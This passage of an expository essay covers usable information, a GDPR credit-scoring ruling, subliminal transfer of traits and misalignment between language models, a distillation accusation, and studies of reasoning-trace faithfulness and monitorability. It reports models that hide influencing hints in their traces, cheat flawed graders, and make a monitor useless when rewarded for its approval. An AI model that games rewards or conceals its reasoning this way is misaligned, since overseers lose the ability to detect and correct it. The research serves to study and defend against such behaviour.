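A linear probe, a larger probe and a person can extract different amounts from the same activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes this into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to apply. H_V(Y) is the observer's average surprise at Y, in bits, when using the best rule in V that ignores the evidence X. H_V(Y|X) is the average surprise under the best rule that may use X. The **usable information** is the difference:

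I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals mutual information. For an observer with fewer rules it can be much smaller.

A letter-writing program writes "begin" when two secret coins match and "start" when they differ. Together, the coins carry 1 bit of mutual information about the word, but an observer who can only give each coin a weight and add the results gets 0 bits. If someone computes whether the coins match and gives the observer the answer, the same observer gets the full bit.

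No computation t could have increased the mutual information, because of a theorem known as the data processing inequality:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Usable information has no such limit. An encrypted message, like the encrypted PDF in the dispute over memorization, carries practically all the information in the original text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Xu and colleagues point out that decryption makes that information usable without adding mutual information. A neural network does something similar when its layers turn pixels into features that a simple rule can use to pick out the dogs.

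A probe is one choice of V. A linear probe measures what is usable with linear rules, and the control task shows how much those rules can achieve by memorizing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases. It compares the probabilities an observer would give the actual outcome with and without the evidence, and is negative when the evidence misleads the observer.

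The two standards can then be seen as one measure with different observers. The measure gives the statistical form of the dependence standard when V contains every possible rule, and it approximates the recognizability standard when V contains only the rules that people can apply. American copyright law already uses two observers in this way, relying on experts for copying in fact and on lay listeners for wrongful taking.

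Usable information measures correlation, so it cannot distinguish influence from a common cause. It also doesn't reveal what a model uses, as the phrase boundaries in BERT show. Nobody can write down the full set of rules a person can apply, so researchers have to estimate it from behaviour.

People turn out to have slightly more rules than they are aware of. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph. One version had an alteration that pushed networks towards "sheep", for example, and the other an alteration that pushed them towards "chair", while the photograph showed neither. Asked which looked more like a sheep, people agreed with the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. An answer that is right 56% of the time carries about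 0.01 bits, against 1 bit for a perfect one. (Earlier experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* had found agreement close to chance after controlling for superficial cues such as colour.)

A court would be unlikely to count a hundredth of a bit of information as recognition. But an observer can extract more with more viewing time, more examples or better instruments, so whoever applies the recognizability standard has to specify what the observer may use. Interpretability tools let people extract more information from a network without adding any to it, much as a key makes an encrypted message readable.

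### The formula behind a refused phone contract

The Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract faced this problem with a credit assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court had decided that Dun & Bradstreet broke EU data protection law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least adequate reasons why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice.

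The answer, in February 2025, was that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. An algorithm on its own is not concise or intelligible enough, so the company must explain it instead (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*).

An invented formula shows the difference. Suppose a company accepts customers with at least 60 points, where

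points = 50 + 4 × (years at current address) − 15 × (missed bills)

A customer has lived at the same address for five years, and the company's file records one missed bill. She gets 55 points and is refused a contract. The formula alone does not show her that the file contains a missed bill. If the company tells her that she would have had 70 points and a contract without it, she can reply that she has paid every bill and ask for a correction. A real system may have hundreds of inputs, and a neural network may have millions of parameters. A printout of those parameters, together with her data, would completely determine the decision, but she could use almost none of that information.

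The court suggested stating how different data would have changed the result. Such a statement reports counterfactual influence, as the dependence standard requires, in terms a person can recognize. Under the ruling, a company that objects that an explanation might reveal trade secrets must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

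An analyst still has to choose which data to vary and what to hold fixed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", a standard method for explaining the word "noir" gives most of the credit to the French words already written. If the analyst holds those words fixed and divides the credit among the words of the prompt, "black" gets the most. Both results are correct answers to different questions. Similarly, in a credit assessment, a longer time at one address might go with a longer banking history, and an explanation that changes only the time at the address could wrongly suggest that the customer would get a contract by staying there longer.

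The smallest change that reverses a decision may also be impossible for any customer to understand. For an image classifier, that change is often an adversarial alteration, which is useless as an explanation even though it is an accurate counterfactual. A lender whose network reads raw transaction records could have the same problem. It could limit its explanations to changes in data with familiar names, such as income or missed payments, but the network might have relied mainly on something else. Or it could train the network to depend on such data and perhaps lose some accuracy, as happened with the tissue samples.

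## Traits passed between models through number sequences

An image classifier can learn from changes to its training images that are invisible to people, and language models can learn from text in a similar way. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers written by another model. They called this subliminal learning. The lists never mention owls, but a model trained on them names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal.

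### The experiment and its filter

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights. They gave one model, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. They then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, then asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers containing the word rose from a baseline of 8.9% to as much as 50.4% if training and test both used the model's standard opening message. The share reached as much as 97.9% if both used a message that called the model ChatGPT.

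Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also used teachers with an instruction to hate the animal.

| Student | Names a cat as an animal it loves | Names a cat as an animal it hates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training on numbers | 8% | 0% |
| Trained on numbers from a teacher that loves cats | 42% | 0% |
| Trained on numbers from a teacher that hates cats | 39% | 20% |

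The 20% comes almost entirely from one of three students, so for cats the students picked up the subject of the instruction but mostly not the attitude. For the colour crimson, the attitude mattered. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that a student can pick up a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's own trait. An investigator who worked backwards from a student's preference could therefore blame the wrong teacher.

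### Harmful traits and skills

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, models that give harmful or deceptive answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on these teachers' numbers, code or reasoning traces inherited the misalignment.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models on bad advice and other harmful responses about medicine, finance or sports. The students started from the same well-behaved model and trained only on harmless prompts. In one version, the student wrote all the responses, and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given each token. The misalignment still passed to the student, more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's own responses. The training data affected how much misalignment a student inherited from a given teacher, but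 the teacher determined which kinds of task the misalignment affected most. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data.

Skills can also pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model fine-tuned to count letters in lists of words. A student trained on this teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting task, while the teacher scored 95.2%.

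### Searching the numbers for the trait

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that the numbers do contain the information. They look for the instruction that makes a set of number lists most probable. If the teacher wrote the lists under instruction s*, the model's average forecasting error on them under some other instruction s is

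error(s) = uncertainty under s* + divergence between the forecasts under s* and s

The divergence is never negative and is zero when s is the true instruction, so with enough data no other instruction can fit the data better. In the experiments, the average error was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the true one, a difference of about 0.16 bits per token. Over a thousand tokens the difference is about 160 bits, so anyone who has the model and guesses the instruction can easily confirm that it fits better than no instruction.

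Guessing the instruction is the hard part. One method showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and the scores of its earlier guesses. For the lists from a cat-loving teacher, the model proposed an instruction for a strict solver of number puzzles. Six other methods searched for token strings that reduced the error. Some strings reduced it considerably, but they were mostly gibberish. None of the seven methods named the animal in any of 20 runs.

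Hu and colleagues' own method, SALVE, succeeded in 18 of 20 cases. It puts a block of trainable numbers where the instruction would go, adjusts them until the model predicts the lists well, and asks the same model to put the block into words. It keeps the sentences that most reduce the prediction error.

The lists thus hold usable information about the trait for an observer who has the model that wrote them, but practically none for a human reader. Other models may get little from them either. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a change to a model's activations that represents a trait helps the model predict lists written by a copy of itself with that trait. When they made the corresponding change to OLMo, it became worse at predicting lists from a different model, Qwen.

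### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why copies of one model are so susceptible. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few lines. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher then acquires a trait, which shifts its parameters by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs used for training, here the numbers, respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training to close that gap moves the student by

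δ = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the step size. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step moves it towards the teacher or sideways. This is true even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the teacher acquired the trait through one small training step, the student's step will strengthen the trait or leave it unchanged.

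For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b. Its liking for owls is 3a + b, and the numbers it outputs depend on a + b. Training it to like owls raises a by 3 and b by 1, so its liking rises by 10 and a + b rises by 4. A student trained to match the new numbers has to raise a + b by 4. Gradient descent does this by adding 2 to each parameter. This raises the student's liking for owls by 8, although none of its training examples were about owls.

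Suppose the student is a different model, whose numbers depend on b − a. To raise its number output by 4, training lowers a by 2 and raises b by 2, so the liking falls by 4. With two unrelated models, the square in the proof becomes a product of two different quantities, which can be positive or negative.

Small networks behave as the theorem predicts. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits, and a student trains only to match some of the teacher's other outputs on random noise. The student then classifies digits far better than chance, but only if both networks started with the same random parameters. Zhang and Chen caution that the theorem guarantees only the first training step. If the teacher has moved far from its starting parameters, the student can learn to match its outputs in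 later steps without acquiring the trait.

### What carries the trait, and when it fails to pass

Zur and colleagues found that raising a model's probability for "owl" also raised its probability for certain numbers, such as "087", and suggested that these linked tokens carried a preference for owls between models. Schrodi and colleagues removed the linked tokens, but the preference still transferred. They traced the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, most of the effect disappeared.

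According to Blank and colleagues, the teacher's instruction acts much like a single vector added to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector because adding one helps it reproduce the numbers. That vector also affects the student's answers about animals. For Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's stated preferences, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals either. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector does not explain the whole effect.

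Transfer also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening message it had seen during training. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact of the training settings.

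That conclusion may be too reassuring. Hu and colleagues could recover the trait from number lists even when the student had not learned it. Changing the student's training also produced transfer in models that had previously shown none. A developer who sees no transfer may therefore see it after changing the training method, because the information is already in the data.

Transfer does not always require a shared starting point either. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) excluded a company's name from what the student had to learn, but the student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average. Related words carried the preference despite the exclusion, because models tend to represent similar words in similar ways. This kind of transfer did not depend on the starting point.

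Evidence from realistic training is mixed. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied a common method in which a student model makes several attempts at each task and a second model, the judge, scores them. The students wrote only invented syllables or numbers, and each judge favoured a particular animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of models and settings, the student's preferences shifted detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically a few per cent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and the students' choices barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. However, they found that judges favouring undesirable behaviour, such as rudeness, could affect the students' answers. Askin and colleagues also cite a study of a production training process in which models had learned to exploit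 flaws in their scoring. Filtering out examples of this did not prevent later misalignment.

### Six companies accused of distillation

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training their models on the outputs of American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The accusation is that the Chinese models depend on the American ones, which can be true even if users recognize nothing American in their answers.

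Account records are the most direct evidence. The agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. Like proof of access in a copyright case, such records can show that somebody collected a model's outputs on a large scale, but not that the outputs went into a particular model. A start-up running many automated agents might have similar records. The link to a company is even weaker if the requests came through resellers. The agencies call these resellers "transfer stations" and say the Chinese companies used them to hide their identity. Account records also don't cover models that anyone can download and run privately, such as GPT-oss-20b, which the advisory lists among Moonshot's sources.

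Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It alleges that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period stated. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying records.

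A statistical fingerprint, such as an unusual similarity between two models' answers, corresponds to similarity in copyright. It can lead to false attributions when the similarity has a common cause. For example, the web contains many chatbot answers, so a developer that trained only on web pages could end up with a model that resembles ChatGPT. A fingerprint can also miss real distillation, because later training may erase the resemblance.

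Error rates for distillation tests are hard to establish outside the laboratory because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Even a good test can mislead if distillation is rare. Suppose a test catches 95% of distilled models and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If one model in 50 is distilled, about half of the flagged models will not have been distilled.

Planted errors would be stronger evidence. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. A company that recorded its alterations could later look for them in a rival's model, as Rural looked for its fictitious telephone listings in Feist's directory. But anyone wrongly suspected would pay for answers that the supplier had deliberately made worse.

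Subliminal learning suggests a way to test whether two models descend from the same original weights. If a trait passes from one to the other through filtered numbers, they probably share a starting point. The test could miss a shared origin, because transfer often fails between copies of the same model, or wrongly indicate one, because the kind of transfer Madl studied can occur between unrelated models. It would also be of little help in assessing the agencies' accusation, since a company can distil a rival's outputs into a model with entirely different weights.

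Distillation is a standard technique, and the agencies accept it as a legitimate research method. They object to how the companies obtained the outputs and how heavily they relied on them. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. The agencies describe distillation as central to the Chinese companies' development strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Better tests could help settle how much of the Chinese models' capability derives from American ones, but not whether a company should be free to learn from a product it has paid for.

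### Blame for a trait that nobody could have seen

Suppose a company trains a customer service model on number puzzles written by another model, and the new model then recommends dangerous medicines. A reviewer who read every puzzle and found nothing wrong was not careless. But a rule based only on what a reader can recognize in the training data would also clear everyone else, including a supplier who planted the trait on purpose.

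The supplier is clearly to blame in that case. A supplier who didn't know about the trait is less clearly to blame, but had the teacher model and could have tested its behaviour, which is much easier than finding the trait in the numbers. If the customer took the outputs secretly and in breach of the supplier's terms, there seems little reason to hold the supplier responsible for the result.

The company that trained the student chose the teacher and could have tested the student before release. Since 2025 it could also have known that filtering the data might not be enough. Amjith and colleagues describe a check that needs neither the training data nor the teacher. It compares the student's weights with the original model's and ranks 12,688 English words by how strongly the change points towards each. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for the other six.

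At a threshold that caught 90% of students with a trait, the check flagged none of ten students without one. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. The check also tests for simple concepts such as animals and colours. Madl found that a tendency to agree with users' false statements could pass to a student and go undetected in four different audits. A company that had run every available test and missed such a trait would have a good defence, unless it had reason to distrust the teacher.

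Records of a model's origins would make these judgements easier. They would need to cover which model generated each part of the training data, its version, any instructions it was following, and the original weights of both teacher and student. An auditor could then check whether the two started from the same weights and search the data with the right model. The auditor could also estimate the counterfactual influence by training a second student on numbers that the same teacher generated without the suspect instruction or fine-tuning.

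An influence function cannot replace such records. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even someone who correctly traced a behaviour to the numbers responsible would not understand how the two were related. A record of who wrote the numbers supplies that connection. A developer wrongly accused of distillation could also use it to show where its data came from. But a company that bought outputs through a reseller to conceal their origin has no reason to record it honestly, and one that collects text from the web often cannot tell which pages a model wrote.

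## Reasoning traces: what moved the answer and what the trace says

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning trace named everything that influenced the answer, an investigator could learn what shaped the answer by reading the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces name these influences by adding hints to multiple-choice questions.

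In one experiment, researchers asked each question with and without a hint. If the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they concluded that the hint had influenced it, then checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Comparing the answers applies the dependence standard, because only the hint differs between the prompts, while searching the trace applies the recognizability standard. Reading the trace alone would miss the influence of a hint that changed the answer but was never mentioned.

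*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes their main results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. After further training had taught models to exploit such hints for reward, fewer than 2% of traces mentioned doing so.

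### Five hints and twelve models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random and used it in every hint. One kind of hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so it added no text for a model to mention in its trace. The other five kinds were statements, and they led to 10,276 switched answers. Young used two automatic methods to check whether the model acknowledged the hint in each trace. One used a single language model as a judge, and the other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

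| What the hint said | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
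| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

Some of the switches may have been accidents. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and almost any change to a prompt can make a model switch between two answers it rates about equally likely. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list produced 186 switches. Suppose 186 of the switches for each of the other hints were also accidental, and none of those traces mentioned the hint. The difference between the hints would then shrink but not disappear, with the rate for the earlier conversation rising from 35.5% to about 50% and the rate for unauthorized access rising from 79.4% to about 84%.

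The models differed even more than the hints did.

| Model | According to the judge | According to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
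| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Model size explains little of this variation. QwQ and the larger OLMo model both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates are 25 percentage points apart. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

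The type of hint that traces acknowledge most often in one experiment may rarely be acknowledged in another. In Young's data, the leaked answer key had the highest rate. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), traces for logic problems acknowledged leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and hints that appealed to a wish to please 17–47% of the time. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage for how honest a model's traces are would therefore mean little without the wording of the hints.

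### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The two methods disagree most on the professor hint. The keyword search counts any trace that mentions what the professor believes, while the judge had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. At least 43% of the traces for this hint passed the keyword search but failed the judge's test.

Suppose a model mentions in its trace that a professor favours answer C, then works through the chemistry and arrives at C. A reader would credit the chemistry, even though the model chose a different answer when the prompt left out the professor's opinion. The stricter test, which requires the trace to acknowledge the professor's influence, is better for an investigator who wants to know why the model gave this answer. A bare mention is enough for a reviewer who only needs a warning that the prompt contained something suspicious. The choice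 of test also affects which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh when the judge scores the traces and first when they are scored by keywords.

A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of traces referred to the hint but only 28.6% of answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 72.2% of cases for the earlier-conversation hint and 62.7% for the unauthorized-access hint.

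In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), traces acknowledged 43.6% of the hints that played on a wish to please the user. When asked directly afterwards, the models confirmed having seen 89.1% of these hints. A model can see a hint without using it, so a follow-up question can produce false attributions.

### How much a monitor can gain from a trace

A monitor that looks for cheating does not need a complete account of what moved the output. It only needs the trace to help it predict whether the output cheats. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when a trace can do this. They use four variables:

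- X, the prompt
- Z, the reasoning trace
- O, the output, such as a finished program
- Y, the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the program cheats

The model writes the trace from the prompt, then writes the output from the prompt and the trace. The property depends only on the prompt and the output. The conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X) measures how much, on average, a reader who already knows the prompt learns about the property from the trace.

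Let δ be the gain in accuracy from reading the trace: how often the best possible monitor is right with the prompt and the trace, minus how often it is right with the prompt alone. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

with information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If the trace carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most √0.04, or 0.2. A monitor that is right half the time from the prompt could be right at most 70% of the time with the trace.

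The proof tracks how reading the trace changes the monitor's forecast. For example, the monitor might put the chance of cheating at 50% from the prompt alone and at 60% after reading the trace. If the monitor always predicts the more likely outcome, its accuracy cannot rise by more than the total change in its probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that change is at most the square root of twice the divergence between the old and new forecasts. The average divergence over all traces is the mutual information.

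The limit can be halved because probabilities add up to 1. Any gain for one outcome comes with equal total losses among the others, so no outcome can gain more than half of the total change. With this tighter limit, 0.02 nats allow a gain of at most 0.1. A simple case comes very close to it. If the prompt alone gives cheating a 50% probability, and every trace moves that to either 60% or 40%, the mutual information is about 0.02 nats and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

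High accuracy requires much more information. Anwar and colleagues calculate that when a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%. The 0.53 bits needed for 90% accuracy is the same as the figure for the word that agreed with a secret coin nine times out of ten.

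Accuracy is a poor measure when cheating is rare. Suppose a model cheats on one task in a hundred overall, but on 30% of tasks with certain traces. The best guess for each of those traces is still that the model did not cheat, so δ is zero. But a reviewer with time to check a few outputs by hand would start with those traces.

The analysis is also limited because it defines the property Y by the output. Y is therefore the same for a program that fails because of an honest mistake and an identical program that the model wrote to deceive. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to monitors that look for properties of the model itself, such as whether it is aware of being in a test.

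### Dependence on the wrong thing

If the output did not depend on the trace at all, reading the trace could not help a monitor. The converse does not hold. Anwar and colleagues show this by splitting the information that the trace carries about the output:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is everything the trace reveals about the output. The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. The left side can be large even when the first term on the right is zero.

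For example, suppose a model writes a program with ten variables and has two equally good names for each. It chooses all ten names in its trace. Whatever the trace contains, the program is equally likely to solve the task properly or to cheat. The trace then carries 10 bits of information about the program, one for each name, but none about whether the program cheats. A monitor that reads the trace can do no better than chance at telling whether it does.

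An investigator who measured only the dependence between trace and output would find it very strong and might conclude that the traces were safe to rely on. The dependence standard must therefore specify which feature of the output matters. Courts face a similar choice when they ask whether a defendant copied protected expression or only facts.

### Misreading the trace and misjudging the output

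The theorem describes a perfect monitor. A real one has to predict from the trace what the model will produce and then judge whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call a failure to predict the output correctly the **information gap**. **Elicitation error** is a failure to judge it correctly. They measure each as an average divergence between the monitor's probabilities and the true ones, and prove that

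loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

If each error is 0.01 nats, a real monitor can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate than a perfect one.

Suppose a trace outlines, in terse notes, a program for calculating sales tax. A monitor that misreads the notes and predicts a different program has an information gap. Another monitor may predict the program exactly but fail to detect that it works only for the two amounts in the test. This is an elicitation error, and reading the notes more accurately would not fix it.

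Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's traces and outputs. They can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it more time or defining more clearly the property it should look for. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. Using the model as its own monitor would remove the information gap, since its forecasts of its own outputs are correct by definition, but the developer would then have to trust the model's judgement of its own conduct.

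In theory, the finished output always gives a monitor at least as much information about the property as the trace alone does. In practice, a trace can hold more usable information, because a plan in plain English is easier to interpret than a long program. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

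### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Whether traces stay informative depends partly on training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, and a reward makes the better attempts more likely in future. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for mutual information between trace and output. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and for each output o with trace z the software calculates

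log p(o|x,z) − log [ average of p(o|x,zₖ) over all 16 traces zₖ ]

An output earns a high reward if its own trace predicts it much better than the other traces. If an output has probability 0.9 given its own trace and 0.1 given each of the other 15, the average over all 16 is 0.15 and the score is log(0.9/0.15) = log 6, or 1.79 nats. If all 16 traces give it a probability of 0.9, the score is zero. The software also divides by the length of the output and caps the reward. The calculation needs no monitor or labels for cheating.

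They tested this reward in three environments, each with a flaw that let a model score well without solving the task:

- **Programming.** The model sees two of the three tests that its program should pass, and the reward depends only on those two.
- **Mathematics.** The grader accepts the correct answer to a hard problem but also any negative number.
- **Formalization.** The model translates a theorem into the formal language Lean, and the reward requires only that the result compiles, even if it says nothing of substance.

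All the main runs used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. One version of each experiment rewarded only task performance. Another also rewarded traces in which a monitor found no sign of cheating. A third added the mutual information reward. As a baseline, Anwar and colleagues replaced that reward with one for each correct verdict by the monitor. This baseline requires knowing which outputs actually involve cheating.

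The table gives the results at the end of training. Its last column is the accuracy of an imaginary monitor that never flags cheating, which is 100% minus the cheating rate.

| Environment and reward | Outputs that cheat | Correct outputs | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy if it never suspected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: task only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 4% |
| with monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
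| with monitor and mutual information | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
| with monitor and true labels | 5% | 79% | 94% | 95% |
| Mathematics: task only | 99% | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| with monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| with monitor and mutual information | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
| with monitor and true labels | 1% | 26% | 94% | 99% |
| Formalization: task only | 85% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| with monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
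| with monitor and mutual information | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |
| with monitor and true labels | 6% | 32% | 81% | 94% |

Rewarding the monitor's approval made the monitor nearly useless, with accuracy within a few points of what it would have scored by clearing every output. In mathematics and formalization, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward covered only the task, so traces can lose their value without any reward for the monitor's approval.

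The mutual information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three environments. Perhaps a trace with genuine working makes a genuine solution easier to predict than a shortcut, so rewarding a stronger link between trace and answer favours genuine solutions. It is less clear whether the monitor got better at catching the cheating that remained. When only 1% of outputs involve cheating, a monitor can be 94% accurate without catching any cheating. In formalization, where a quarter of the outputs still involved cheating, the monitor did worse than if it had cleared everything.

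Formalization also shows in practice that dependence is not enough. Measured mutual information was slightly higher with the monitor's reward (0.023 nats) than with the true labels (0.018), but the monitor's accuracy was 1% in one case and 81% in the other. The measurements are rough, and some of the estimates for mathematics are negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

A readable trace can still omit much of the reasoning behind the output. A language model graded the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of that reasoning they contain. Legibility was above 3.9 in every version. In formalization with the monitor's reward, legibility was 4.0 but coverage was under 1, so someone who checked only that the traces made sense would have found nothing wrong. The mutual information reward raised coverage in formalization to about 2.5.

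### Traces that repeat the answer

A model could earn the mutual information reward by copying its output into the trace. The trace would then predict the output perfectly but give a monitor no information beyond the output itself. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by searching each trace for the complete output and comparing the results with those from models they had trained to solve the task properly.

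In programming, no trace contained the whole program. In mathematics, 76% of traces contained the final answer, as did 84% of the comparison model's, since people and models usually state a result while working it out. In formalization, 53% of traces contained the complete output, while none of the comparison model's did. Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies as drafts because they typically ended about four fifths of the way through the trace and the model sometimes revised them. Deleting all copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in any environment.

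They also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, about the reward. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. That share rose to 55.1% when the prompt explained that predictable answers would score well, and to 26.0% when it described the calculation. The judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the measured mutual information rose only modestly. The comparison between traces helps explain the small rise. If all 16 attempts at a multiple-choice question end in B, writing "B" in every trace earns nothing, because each trace predicts the other outputs equally well.

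Still, a rise from 4% to 55% shows that knowing about the reward changed the model's behaviour, even if copying earned it little. Another weakness is that the reward measures how well the trace predicts the output for the model itself, so a trace can score well without being informative to an outside reader. The mutual information reward was also less effective in a fourth environment, where the task conflicted directly with the monitor's reward.

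### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

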